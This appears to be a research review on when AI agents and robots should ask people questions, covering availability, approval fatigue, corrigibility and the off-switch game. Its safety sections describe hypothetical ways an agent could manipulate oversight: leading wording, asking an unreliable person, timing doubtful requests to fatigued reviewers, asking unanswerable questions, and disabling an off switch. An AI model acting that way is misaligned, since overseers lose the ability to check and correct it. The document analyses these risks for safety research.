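The system can ask three professors, whose β values are 0, 0.01 and 50. The first answers at random. The third prefers application papers almost every time whether they are worth 8 or 6, so the answers can't show how large the difference is. The second can sometimes be more informative in principle, as Freedman and colleagues suggest, but would choose application papers 50.75% of the time if they were worth 8 and 50.25% if they were worth 6. The system would need roughly 100,000 answers to tell these rates apart with 95% confidence, compared with about 24 from a professor whose β was 1.

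Freedman and colleagues ran the method 25 times on each of 20 versions of this problem, with 1,000 steps per run. The method learned the value of each kind of paper much more accurately, and earned more reward, when it could choose the professor than when it got one at random. With random professors, it recommended all the conferences about equally often and usually failed to find the best one. Most of the advantage probably came from avoiding the two professors who were close to guessing. The method also earned more reward than methods that explored for a fixed number of steps and then stopped asking, but those relied entirely on the second professor, so they are a weak comparison.

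Active teacher selection was also applied to a simulated vaccine trial, where the "teachers" were a symptom survey costing $1.20, an antigen test costing $42 and a laboratory test costing $62. It found the best vaccine with few tests. But choosing treatments at random without testing anyone earned slightly more during the trial, because it avoided the cost of the tests. If information from the trial is useful afterwards, the designer has to include that value in the objective, or the agent may be right not to ask.

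### Finding out who is reliable

Barnett and colleagues assume that the system already knows each teacher's β, but Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate it. If a teacher picks the worse of two items with probability P, the estimate is

β̂ = ln(1/P − 1).

Someone who picks the worse bowl 27% of the time gets an estimate of about 1. Estimates can be compared between people if everyone chooses between the same two items. In 100 simulations with true values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061. That is a typical error of about 0.25, which is large on this scale, though Freedman and colleagues call the result accurate.

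The robot also has to know which item really is worse. When instructions are ambiguous, it often doesn't find out whether an answer was right, so it may need to ask people questions it already knows the answers to. About ten checked answers from each person would usually be enough to tell Ben's 95% accuracy from Ana's 60%. Telling 85% from 80% would take several hundred from each, and the difference would be worth only 0.5 per question under the usual penalties. Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey's office robot instead learns people's accuracy and availability as it works.

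Much of the later research that Freedman and colleagues review models differences between people without choosing whom to ask. They cite a 2025 proof by Shirali and co-authors that a single β can't represent a mixed group. For example, if half the group always picks the better option and the other half guesses, the group is right 75% of the time however large the difference between the options. A single person with β = 1 would be right 75% of the time at a difference of about 1.1 units and 95% of the time at three units. So although an average reliability can be enough to decide whether to ask, an average β can mislead an agent trying to learn how much people care.

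The Hidden Utility Bandit also assumes that all the teachers want the same thing. If Ana likes her soup in the metal bowl and Ben likes his in the plastic one, the robot may treat Ana's honest answers as mistakes and start to ignore her. Freedman later proposed, in 2026, a way to represent different people's values explicitly when filtering an AI system's output. Freedman and colleagues also warn that estimates of rationality could reflect seniority, education or cultural background, leading a system to ask some groups too rarely. They recommend checking the estimates for bias and limiting how unevenly a system distributes its questions. These checks are especially important because someone the robot rarely asks has few chances to correct a low estimate.

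## When the person is busy, impatient or absent

If the trigger for asking depends only on the task, the robot will ask an absent person as readily as a present one. If it gives each bowl a probability of 0.5, its uncertainty is the same whether Ben is at the table or out for a walk. Its uncertainty also stays the same when a question goes unanswered, so it will keep asking unless another rule stops it.

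*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports that four of the five agent harnesses it tested wait indefinitely for someone to approve an action. Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code used to ask by default before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this meant users couldn't start a large task and walk away.

Whether the robot needs to know if anyone is there depends on what silence costs. Take the usual penalties of 1 for the right bowl, 11 for the wrong one and 3 for a question. Suppose the person answers with probability α and is always right. If they don't answer, the robot loses time worth w and then acts on its best guess, which is right with probability p. An answer lowers the expected penalty from 11 − 10p to 4, so the robot should ask if

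α(7 − 10p) > (1 − α)w.

If there is no penalty for waiting (w = 0), α doesn't affect the decision, and the robot should ask whenever p is below 0.7, even if people are rarely there. But if w = 1, a robot with p = 0.5 should ask only if α is above one third, and a robot with p = 0.65 only if α is above two thirds. For the self-driving car approaching the split in the road, w could be very large.

### From oracles to people in offices

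Early planning methods left α out by assuming that someone always answers. For example, Armstrong-Crews and Veloso described the oracular POMDP in 2007. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a planning model for a robot that can't observe everything it needs to know. In the oracular version, the robot can ask an "oracle" for its true state from anywhere, for a fixed penalty. It follows the best plan that involves no questions, and asks only when acting under uncertainty would reduce its reward by more than the penalty.

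Rosenthal and colleagues replaced the oracle with people in known offices, who can help only when the robot is outside their door. They called their model a HOP-POMDP, for "human observation provider". The chance of a correct answer at location s is the person's availability α_s times their accuracy η_s, and the penalty for asking applies only if they answer. If nobody answers, the robot takes the best action it can without help. It doesn't repeat the question, because in the model the same person would respond the same way again.

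A robot can learn from silence if it has data on how often each person answers. Suppose it is equally likely to be outside either of two offices, whose occupants answer 70% and 40% of the time. If nobody answers, the probability that it is outside the second office rises from one half to two thirds, because silence is twice as likely there.

The robot usually has to learn these numbers as it works. After each question, it updates its estimate of availability at every location where it might be:

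α̂_s ← (1 − b(s)/t) × α̂_s + (b(s)/t) × r.

Here b(s) is the probability that the robot is at location s, t is the number of runs so far, and r is 1 if someone answered and 0 if not. The robot updates its estimate of accuracy in a similar way. It recalculates its plan only when a statistical test shows, with 95% confidence, that people's behaviour no longer matches the estimates behind the plan.

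Rosenthal and colleagues tested this on a small problem with five states. From state 1, the robot chooses between two moves. One leads to state 2 with probability 0.75 and state 3 with probability 0.25, and the other reverses these probabilities. A second move then takes it to state 4, which has a reward of −10, or state 5, which has a reward of +10. The move that leads from state 2 to state 5 leads from state 3 to state 4, so the robot needs to know which state it is in. States 2 and 3 each have a person in them, and an answer from either person subtracts 1 from the robot's reward.

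When these people's true availabilities were 70% and 40% and they never made mistakes, the robot estimated 67% and 41%. The estimates settled within 1,000 to 2,000 runs. The robot recalculated its plan 20 to 30 times, while earlier learning methods needed a thousand to a million recalculations on problems of similar size. Even so, 1,000 runs would take a household robot a long time.

The availability estimates may never become exact, because the learning rule can attribute silence to the wrong person. If the robot is 75% sure it is in state 2 but is really in state 3, the rule attributes three quarters of the silence to the person in state 2, who never heard the question. Someone who always answers will therefore look less available than they are if the robot sometimes confuses their office with an empty one. This is hard to avoid because the robot asks where it is when it is unsure.

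Rosenthal and colleagues used a survey of 78 offices in a real building to estimate availability. On a map of one part of the building, with 37 offices, the planner chose a longer route because more people were likely to be in along it than along the shortest one. It could not have made this choice from information about the corridors alone.

Other planners use the same quantities but don't learn them. *HARPS* (Burks, Ray and colleagues, 2021) describes a drone that searches for a moving target and asks a remote operator questions, such as whether the target is south of a lake. The designer sets the operator's availability and accuracy in advance as fixed numbers. Each question carries a penalty of 1, answered or not, and catching the target earns a reward of 100. With human help, the drone caught the target about twice as often as it did alone, but this comparison doesn't show how much the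 two fixed numbers contributed.

### Busy people and repeated questions

A robot that has only a single availability figure for each person can't distinguish someone who never helps from someone who is in a hurry today. Nanavati and colleagues separated the two in a virtual office with 140 online participants. Each participant played a computer technician who moved between rooms to do maintenance, and a delivery robot sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. The researchers varied how much time participants had for each task and how often the robot asked when it met them.

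The robot's main problem was getting any help at all. Of its 1,260 requests, participants ignored 45.3% and clicked "Can't Help" for 21.3%. They led the robot to the right room for 29.3%, and for the remaining 4.1% they helped inaccurately or clicked by mistake.

The researchers fitted this model to the data:

P(help) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)), where f = h − 0.05 − 5.90b − 8.60bρ.

Busyness, b, is the shortest time in which the person could reach their next task divided by the time they have. The frequency of asking, ρ, is the share of the last five encounters in which the robot asked for help. Latent helpfulness, h, is the person's lasting tendency to help. For a typical person, with h = 0, the model gives these chances of help:

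| Person's situation | Robot asks at one encounter in five | Robot asks at every encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Free time (b = 0) | 49% | 49% |
| Just enough time to help (b = 1/7) | 24% | 11% |
| Barely enough time for their own task (b = 1/3) | 7% | Under 1% |

Frequent questions therefore more than halve the chance that someone with a little time to spare will help, but they make no difference when the person is free. People also vary a great deal. When free, someone one standard deviation above average would help 92% of the time, while someone one standard deviation below would help only 8% of the time.

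In a second study, the robot earned 1 point for reaching the right room and lost 0.2 points for each question. Without help, it picked one of 31 rooms at random. If only the current encounter counts, asking is worthwhile when the chance of getting help is above about 21%. The robot should therefore ask a typical person who is free, but not one who is in a hurry. It should ask someone with just enough time only if it has rarely asked them before. Its uncertainty about the building is the same in all three cases, so if it decided based on the task alone, it would ask at every encounter.

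Predicting well whether someone would help required both individual differences and information about busyness and frequency. The full model was right in 78% of cases, compared with 70% for a model without individual differences and 71% for one without busyness and frequency. The two simpler models did little better than always predicting "no help", which was right 69% of the time.

The second study compared robots using these three models. Each person in two groups of 50 met a robot using the full model and a robot using one of the simpler models, 20 times each.

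| Model | Average reward | Questions | Times helped | Times refused or ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2.74 | 7.8 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| No individual differences | 1.87 | 9.6 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| No busyness or frequency | 1.80 | 10.4 | 3.5 | 6.9 |

The full model got slightly more help with fewer questions, mainly by avoiding requests that people would have refused or ignored. But the robot had exact information about how busy each person was, which a real robot would have to estimate from signs such as walking speed or calendar entries. Nanavati and colleagues also warn that a robot that seeks out helpful people could burden women more, because people often expect women to be more helpful. They suggest penalizing repeated requests to the same person.

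### People who answer without reading

It is easy to detect when someone ignores a robot, but people who are tired of questions may instead keep answering without paying attention. This often happens when software agents ask for permission. Permission requests differ from clarification questions because the agent has already chosen an action and the person only has to approve it. But the trigger is similar in that it usually depends on the type of action, not on how many requests the person has just seen.

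Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, where people stop looking closely at what they approve. Users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That rate alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because most of the requests are probably safe.

A test with deliberately dangerous commands is more informative. Hyrax reports that Anthropic's testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier caught 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Long sessions may differ from short ones in other ways, and Anthropic was arguing for its automated mode, but the decline is large enough to be hard to dismiss. Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's proposed plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. They may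 pay more attention to a few substantial questions than to many small ones.

People may overestimate how carefully they read permission requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed they read them carefully, while one interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts and another sometimes bypassed permissions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without prompts, some to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision, for example by naming a script without showing what it would do.

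This kind of fatigue makes people's answers less reliable but has almost no effect on whether they reply. A robot that learned only whether people replied would rate a person who approves everything as an ideal helper. A designer can reduce the problem without modelling individuals by having the agent ask only about actions that matter and explain their effects. Fewer prompts need not mean less supervision. Experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026).

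### Predicting whether help will work

Even an attentive person may not be able to improve on what the robot would do alone. Jiang and colleagues, at the Australian research agency CSIRO, trained their tunnel-exploring robot to account for this. The robot predicts how much progress it would make alone and how much it would make if the operator stepped in. These predictions help train a policy that decides when to alert the operator.

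The policy learned from 134 recorded missions in simulation. Its reward was highest when an alert led to help and the robot then explored new ground. An unanswered alert lost a point if the robot recovered by itself, but gained a point if the robot stayed stuck. An alert to an absent operator therefore counts as correct if the robot needed help, just as it would with a trigger based on the task.

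The researchers then tested versions of the policy with one or both predictions removed. The simulated operators always responded at once, and their guidance followed patterns from real experts or novices. For comparison, a simpler rule with fixed thresholds sent an alert if the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in more than 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. Figures in the table are in square metres, and "progress" means new area explored in the 10 seconds after an alert.

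| Policy | Area, experts | Progress, experts | Area, novices | Progress, novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 199.0 | 7.1 | 189.7 | 5.3 |
| Learned, no predictions | 220.2 | 10.5 | 198.6 | 6.7 |
| Predicts own progress | 224.5 | 11.2 | 215.9 | 8.1 |
| Predicts effect of help | 226.7 | 12.0 | 203.8 | 9.5 |
| Predicts both | 232.0 | 15.0 | 217.0 | 12.0 |

When a robot that already predicted its own progress also predicted the effect of help (third and fifth rows), progress after an alert rose by 34% with experts and 48% with novices, so the robot chose better moments to ask. But the total area rose by only 3% with experts and 0.5% with novices, and the 0.5% difference could be due to chance. With novices, most of the gain in area came from the robot's prediction of its own progress.

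This comparison probably understates the value of information about the operator. Every learned version had the same training reward, which depended on whether help had worked, so even the version with no explicit predictions could learn something about when people were useful.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the full policy with 20 people supervising a real four-legged robot. Each person completed three ten-minute missions while also checking objects the robot had detected.

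| Result | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned policy explored more with fewer alerts, and participants found it the least demanding. Recovery time, trust and the perceived usefulness of alerts didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of alert. The study didn't include the versions without predictions, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from predicting the effect of help.

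Workload was highest when the robot never asked for anything, because participants had to watch it constantly. Alerts let them concentrate on the other task until the robot needed them. An estimate of the burden of asking misses this benefit if it counts only the interruption.

### Supervisors who may step in

A supervisor can also lose patience with a robot that doesn't ask. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) studied a simulated robot that collected objects from shelves while a person watched. Each time, the robot could try by itself or ask the person to take over, and the person could interrupt if they expected it to fail. The team scored 3 if the robot succeeded, −4 if it failed, 1 if it asked and 0 if the person interrupted.

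The researchers treated trust as a hidden state, either high or low, and estimated its effects from data on 33 participants. When an obstacle made the task hard, people let the robot try 94% of the time if trust was high and 43% if it was low. The resulting policy never asks on easy tasks, and asks on hard ones unless the probability that trust is high exceeds about 0.73.

This threshold follows from the scores alone. The robot succeeds at 75% of hard tasks, so an uninterrupted attempt is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 on average. Asking is worth 1, so trying is better only if the person will let the robot continue at least 80% of the time. The chance that the person lets it continue is 0.43 + 0.51b, where b is the probability that trust is high, and it reaches 80% when b is about 0.73. The full calculation also includes the effect of asking on future trust, but this barely changes the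 result. Mangalindan and colleagues estimate that asking on a hard task turns low trust into high trust 13% of the time, with an uncertainty of 17 percentage points.

They compared this policy with one based on the average chance of interruption. Averaged over everyone, trying a hard task was worth 1.02 and asking was worth 1, so the robot using the average never asked. In a test with usable data from 18 participants, the median score was 84 with the trust-aware policy and 69 without it. Participants also reported more trust in the robot that asked. As in the earlier example of Ana and Ben, an average led to the wrong choice for some people. But participants always took over when the robot asked, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the supervisor is away.

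### Letting people state their limits

A person could tell the agent how many questions they will accept, so that it doesn't have to infer their patience from their behaviour. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated household robot with a daily question budget. At each hourly step, the robot can ask about the person's general intention and then about the specific help they need. Each question uses one unit of the budget, and once the budget reaches zero, the robot has to act on its best guess. Users did not choose the budget, which was a setting in the program.

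The researchers score the robot by dividing its accuracy by 1 plus the average number of questions per step. A robot that is right 60% of the time without asking scores 0.60. If it asks at half the steps, it needs an accuracy above 90% to beat that score, and if it asks at every step, it can't beat it. The score therefore rests on a strong assumption about how much questions bother people, and it counts every question equally.

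Policies trained to weigh errors against questions balanced the two better than most of the prompted models did. They often asked more questions at the start and fewer as they learned the person's routines. The simulated person always answered truthfully, so the training teaches the robot to treat people's answers as true.

A budget also limits questions regardless of the stakes. If the kitchen robot has used its five questions on cups by lunchtime, it can't ask about the metal bowl in the evening. To save a question for the bowl, it would have to predict which tasks were still to come. If each question carries a penalty instead, the robot can still ask a heavily penalised one when a mistake would be worse.

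*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* trains an assistant to take a penalty for asking as an input. The assistant is scored from 0 to 100 for accuracy, and loses a stated number of points for each question it asks and each word of its answer. The researchers generated many conversations with different penalties and trained the model on the ones that scored best. The table shows how often each model asked for clarification on a set of trivia questions, two thirds of which were ambiguous.

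| Model | Question free | Question costs 2 | Question costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 55% | 43% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 34% | 30% | 22% |

The trained model responded sensibly to the price of asking, even at prices it hadn't seen in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more as the price rose, so putting a number in the prompt isn't always enough. But the trained model did much better on average than on individual questions. When raising the price from 0 to 20 should have changed whether it asked, it made the right change only 45% of the time.

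Few people could say whether a question should carry a penalty of 2 points or 20. The researchers leave inferring the penalty from users' preferences or feedback to future work, but doing so would again require estimating something about the person. People could more easily choose between settings such as "ask me freely" and "only if it's serious", which a designer could convert into a penalty.

Limits set in advance can also become outdated. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of 21 proposed permission systems and 5 commercial agents, which found that permissions set beforehand may not suit a later situation. Someone who tells the robot at breakfast to ask freely may be on the phone by noon and asleep by ten at night. Even if they have stated how much an interruption matters to them, the robot still needs a calendar,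 a sensor or a time limit on waiting to deal with their absence.

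## The safety case for leaving people out of the agent's model

In several of the earlier examples, the robot did better when it had some estimate of who would know the answer, get it right or be free to help. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant give safety reasons for avoiding such estimates. They say their arguments aren't decisive, but they ask researchers to put more work into advanced AI systems that don't model people, alongside systems that do.

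Kumar and Garrabrant's main concern is that people will find it harder to check a system's work if the system models people. Suppose an AI system designs a transit network and engineers review the plans. If the system models transit well but doesn't model engineers, a plan that looks good to them probably is good. If it can also predict what engineers approve of, the plan may only look good. They compare this to studying past tests instead of the material, which makes the test score a worse guide to what a student knows.

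For example, suppose half of all plans are good, and the engineers approve every good plan and 10% of the bad ones. An approved plan is then good 91% of the time. If the system knows the engineers well enough to get 60% of its bad plans approved, that figure drops to about 63%, even though the engineers are as careful as before. The answer to a clarifying question similarly checks the robot's guess about what someone wants, and it is less reliable if the robot can influence it.

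Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of an objective, a system meant to solve puzzles will fail to solve them, but one meant to satisfy human preferences may work against them. A good psychological model would also help a faulty system hide what it is doing or manipulate the people in charge. More speculatively, a detailed simulation of a person might have experiences that matter morally, or might pursue aims of its own. They consider the added risk from the second possibility small.

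### What Rohin Shah disputes

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argues that leaving people out would make AI systems much less useful. In Shah's framework, a designer has to pick the right behaviour from a huge number of possibilities, and each bit of information about what people want halves that number. A system with enough of this information to be very useful already understands people well. Shah also thinks avoiding human models would help only in unusual futures, such as one where strong global coordination keeps everyone from building the more useful systems.

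In a 2021 discussion with Garrabrant, Shah argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task. A physics system needs to know little about people, while a sales system needs to know a lot. On this view, a household robot is closer to the sales system, because its job is to do what particular people want. Shah did come to accept that giving a system feedback on how it reasons, as well as on its results, brings in more information about people.

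Garrabrant had also stopped worrying mainly that a system that models people might start manipulating them, and now worried more that overseers would struggle to tell modelling from manipulation. Overseers could more easily check that a system isn't reasoning about people at all. Shah agreed that making that distinction is harder, but was more optimistic that overseers could do it. Shah also warned that a very capable system with goals of its own might start learning about people later, so leaving them out at first would give only temporary protection.

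### Why asking is part of corrigibility

AI safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it helps people correct it. The term often refers to an agent that lets people switch it off. *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) uses it more broadly, for an agent that helps people find and fix mistakes in its design, stay informed about what it does, clarify their own preferences and remain in control.

Asking supports all of these aims. When the robot asks "The plastic bowl or the metal one?", the requester learns what it is about to do, may realize they had no preference, and can decide before anything goes wrong. Christiano also argues that an agent with only a rough idea of someone's preferences can still infer that the person would want it to understand those preferences better. This gives the agent a reason to ask.

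Corrigibility also limits how an agent may ask. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a corrigible agent as one that follows a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. A robot that asks at every opportunity but words its questions to get a particular answer fails this condition.

### An argument in three steps

These ideas suggest an argument for deciding when to ask from the task alone:

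1. An agent that can predict people's answers can choose questions, wording or answerers to get the answer it prefers.
2. An agent that asks because the task is ambiguous doesn't need such predictions.
3. The agent can therefore have this part of corrigibility without the danger of manipulation.

An agent that can predict people's answers can also steer them. Suppose the kitchen robot thinks the requester is equally likely to want either bowl and has learned how people respond to two questions.

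| Question | Answer favours plastic if they want plastic | Answer favours plastic if they want metal | Overall chance that it favours plastic | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which bowl?" | 95% | 5% | 50% | 0.71 bits |
| "The plastic one, right?" | 95% | 85% | 90% | 0.02 bits |

A robot whose goal is to find out which bowl to use should ask the first question. A robot with the same predictions should ask the second if its reward depends on finishing quickly with the user's approval and the plastic bowl is closer.

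A defender of human models could reply that the reward is at fault. The predictions might even help, because the robot could use them to recognize that people would object to being misled. Christiano expects that objection to be fairly easy to predict, and easier than devising the deception. But Garrabrant's later argument still applies, because an inspector would find the same table in both robots and have to work out what each one used it for. In a robot that should have no such table, finding one would be reason enough for concern.

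A robot can recognize that a task is ambiguous without predicting how the requester will answer. A critic could object that the robot's guess about which bowl the requester wants is already a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense, and that the robot can turn this guess into a prediction. If it is 80% sure that the requester wants the plastic bowl and assumes they answer correctly, it expects to hear "plastic" 80% of the time.

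However, this prediction is the same for either wording and for anyone who knows what the requester wants, so it gives the robot no way to make "plastic" more likely. The robot could still avoid an unwelcome answer by not asking, but a designer can prevent this by putting the trigger for asking in separate code that the robot can't change. The premise is therefore too strong as stated, because the robot does predict answers.

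**Asking can weaken oversight even when the assistant doesn't predict the answers.** In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation. The researchers prepared the questions and recommendations in advance, so the assistant didn't need to predict anyone's answers. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke a stated requirement, for example by giving a two-week delivery time when the person needed the lock installed within a week.

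| Result | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Flaws named in a written request | 38% | 30% |

The last difference could be due to chance. People who answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied, but didn't report more trust in the assistant. They accepted a flawed recommendation more often when the flaw was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%).

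Part of this effect may be reasonable, because the assistant that asked questions matched its recommendations to people's preferences, while the other group got options chosen at random. But the people it asked also accepted more recommendations that didn't meet their own requirements, so they were a weaker check on the assistant.

Training could turn this side effect into a strategy. The assistant in this experiment arguably wasn't manipulating anyone, because it didn't choose its questions to get a particular flaw accepted. But if a designer rewards an assistant for satisfied users, training will favour questions that make people feel understood, whether or not they keep checking its work. The assistant wouldn't need to predict anyone's reaction. Kumar and Garrabrant describe a similar problem, in which engineers repeatedly reject systems with visible flaws and so select for flaws they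 can't see. They consider this selection weaker and less worrying than a system's optimization against its own model of people.

A task-based trigger lets a robot ask for clarification without giving it a way to influence the answers, but it doesn't guarantee that asking leaves people in control. It also covers only part of corrigibility. A corrigible robot should also keep people informed, for example, and to do that it needs some idea of what they don't already know.

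### Where the danger begins

The five levels of answerer model from the first section differ in what they let an agent influence. At level one, the agent doesn't ask anyone. At level two, it assumes that every answer is correct, so it can avoid an unwelcome answer only by not asking.

Level three, a single reliability figure for everyone, doesn't help the robot steer the person's answer either. If the robot assumes that people are wrong 20% of the time whatever it asks, no choice of wording, person or moment changes the answer it expects. But the figure does affect whether the robot follows the answer, as in the earlier example where it would take the lid off whatever the person said. If a designer sets the reliability figure too low, the robot will overrule people who are right.

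Steering becomes possible once the estimates differ between the options the agent can choose from. This can happen within level three if the agent has a separate error rate for each kind of question. *Asking What Matters* gives "What is the internal state of the cache manager?" as an example of a question too technical for typical users. An agent trying to keep its own plan could ask such questions on purpose, then proceed when it gets no useful reply.

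At level four, the agent can also choose to ask a convenient person. Suppose the robot is 65% sure about the plastic bowl and would rather use it. Ana is right 60% of the time and Ben 95%. If Ben says "metal", the probability of plastic falls to 9% and the robot has to change its plan. If Ana says "metal", the probability falls only to 55%. The robot can therefore ask Ana and truthfully report that it consulted someone, with no risk that her answer will change what it does.

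At level five, the agent also chooses when to ask. In the Anthropic test described in the previous section, people caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. An agent that knew this could save a doubtful request until the end of a long session.

These estimates also have good uses. Cao and Huang's system, which matches explanations to the user's level, asks users about the limits of a concept because experts are more likely than competent users to know where it stops applying. An agent with a bad objective could use the same answers to work out who was least likely to spot a mistake. As a precaution, a separate program could choose whom to ask and when, using estimates that the agent can't see. That program would also need checking, particularly if its own reward depended on how often people agreed with the agent.

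### Why a robot might need to model the person

Assistance games lead to a different view. In these models, a robot tries to do what a person wants without knowing exactly what that is, and treats the person's behaviour as evidence of it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses one to study when a robot has a reason to let someone stop it.

The robot is considering an action with an unknown value U to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or announce its plan and wait while the person either allows it or switches the robot off. Waiting is therefore a kind of clarifying question. If π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U, the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

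Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

Suppose the robot is about to heat a bowl and is 80% sure it has the right one. Heating the right bowl is worth 10 and heating the wrong one −20, so acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. The value of waiting depends on the person. For people who sometimes make mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the formula

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

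under which mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. A higher β here means a less reliable person, the reverse of β in Freedman and colleagues' formula.

| Person | Allows the right bowl | Allows the wrong bowl | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always decides correctly | 100% | 0% | 8.0 |
| β = 10 | 73% | 12% | 5.4 |
| β = 20 | 62% | 27% | 3.9 |
| Decides at random | 50% | 50% | 2.0 |

The robot should wait in the first two cases and act at once in the other two. The choice also depends on how confident the robot is. If it were 95% sure, acting would be worth 8.5, while waiting for the person with β = 10 would be worth 6.8.

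Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person always decides correctly, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the robot is certain of the action's value, waiting is optimal only with a perfectly rational person. For the cases in between, they assume that the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Waiting is then best exactly when

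(|μ| / σ²) × Pr(C) < E[π′(U)],

where Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and π′ is how quickly the chance of permission rises as the action gets better. The robot therefore has more reason to wait if it is unsure, or if the person's decision depends strongly on whether the action is good.

If the robot treats the off switch as a random event, waiting for the person to decide is never better than both acting and switching itself off. It has a reason to wait only if it expects the person's decision to carry information about the action's value. This seems to count against leaving people out of its model.

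But the robot doesn't need an accurate model of the person for this. At level two it assumes that people always decide correctly, as in the first row of the table, and this gives it the strongest reason to wait. A more accurate estimate of how often people make mistakes gives it less reason to wait. In this model, the level-two assumption makes the robot more willing to accept correction, but it also means the robot sometimes obeys people who are wrong. The theorems about mentors in an earlier section involve a similar tradeoff, because they rely on the designer to find a suitable mentor.

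Deferring to people without modelling their judgement can be unsafe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. A designer could give the switch to a parent instead, so the car wouldn't need to estimate the toddler's judgement. It is harder to decide in advance who should have the switch in every situation a household robot might meet.

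Making the robot less certain to make it safer can also make it less useful. In the simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and adding more uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. The game also assumes that the robot can learn about the action's value only from the person with the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

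Later analyses reach similar conclusions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's rationality. A robot that is too certain and knows the person is irrational has less reason to allow a shutdown. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first sends a signal that the robot uses to estimate their preferences. The robot never disables the switch if the person is fully rational. If the person makes mistakes, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even uncertainty may not be enough, as the person with β = 20 shows.

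Christiano's more basic objection to relying on this incentive is that the robot's model of how people's behaviour reflects their values will inevitably be somewhat wrong. If the robot infers slightly different values from the ones a person would endorse on reflection, it and the person may end up working against each other. Christiano would rather have a robot that switches off because the person wants it to at that moment. It would still need to predict what people want, but only well enough to know that someone who presses "off" wants it off.

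### Whether models of people stay out in practice

An agent can develop a model of the answerer even if its designer doesn't program one. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even a puzzle contains information about whoever set it, and that a system trained on human text and video is much more likely to develop human models than one trained in a computer-generated world. Most of the agents in the recent studies this report covers use language models, which learn from human text.

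Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such a model in LLaMa2Chat-13B. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on conversations in which language models played users with an assigned age, gender, education or social status. The probes identified these attributes correctly 94% to 98% of the time. The researchers then changed the chatbot's internal activity to make it treat the user as, say, older or less educated. With the better of their two methods, the answers changed as expected for 93% to 100% of the test questions. In one case, the chatbot offered direct flights to Hawaii, then said there were none after the researchers set the user's social status to low.

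The probes' accuracy is weaker evidence of a user model than it looks. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on short sequences of words and letters from the same conversations, without using a language model's internal activity. It was right 92% to 98% of the time because the simulated users had revealed their attributes in what they wrote. Garg concludes that the accuracies neither establish nor rule out a user model. The changes to the chatbot's answers are better evidence. They show that the model can use such information when researchers insert it, but not how often it does so by itself.

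In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked mostly from natural conversations and adversarial prompts. They asked three open models multiple-choice questions about the user, then trained a small add-on to compress the models' beliefs into 128 numbers that the researchers could read and edit. Editing these numbers in Llama-3.1-8B changed its answers about the chosen attribute 78% of the time, compared with 13% for random changes of the same size, but it also changed answers about other attributes 37% of the time. Changing the model's beliefs about a user's intentions also made it more or less willing to help with the same request.

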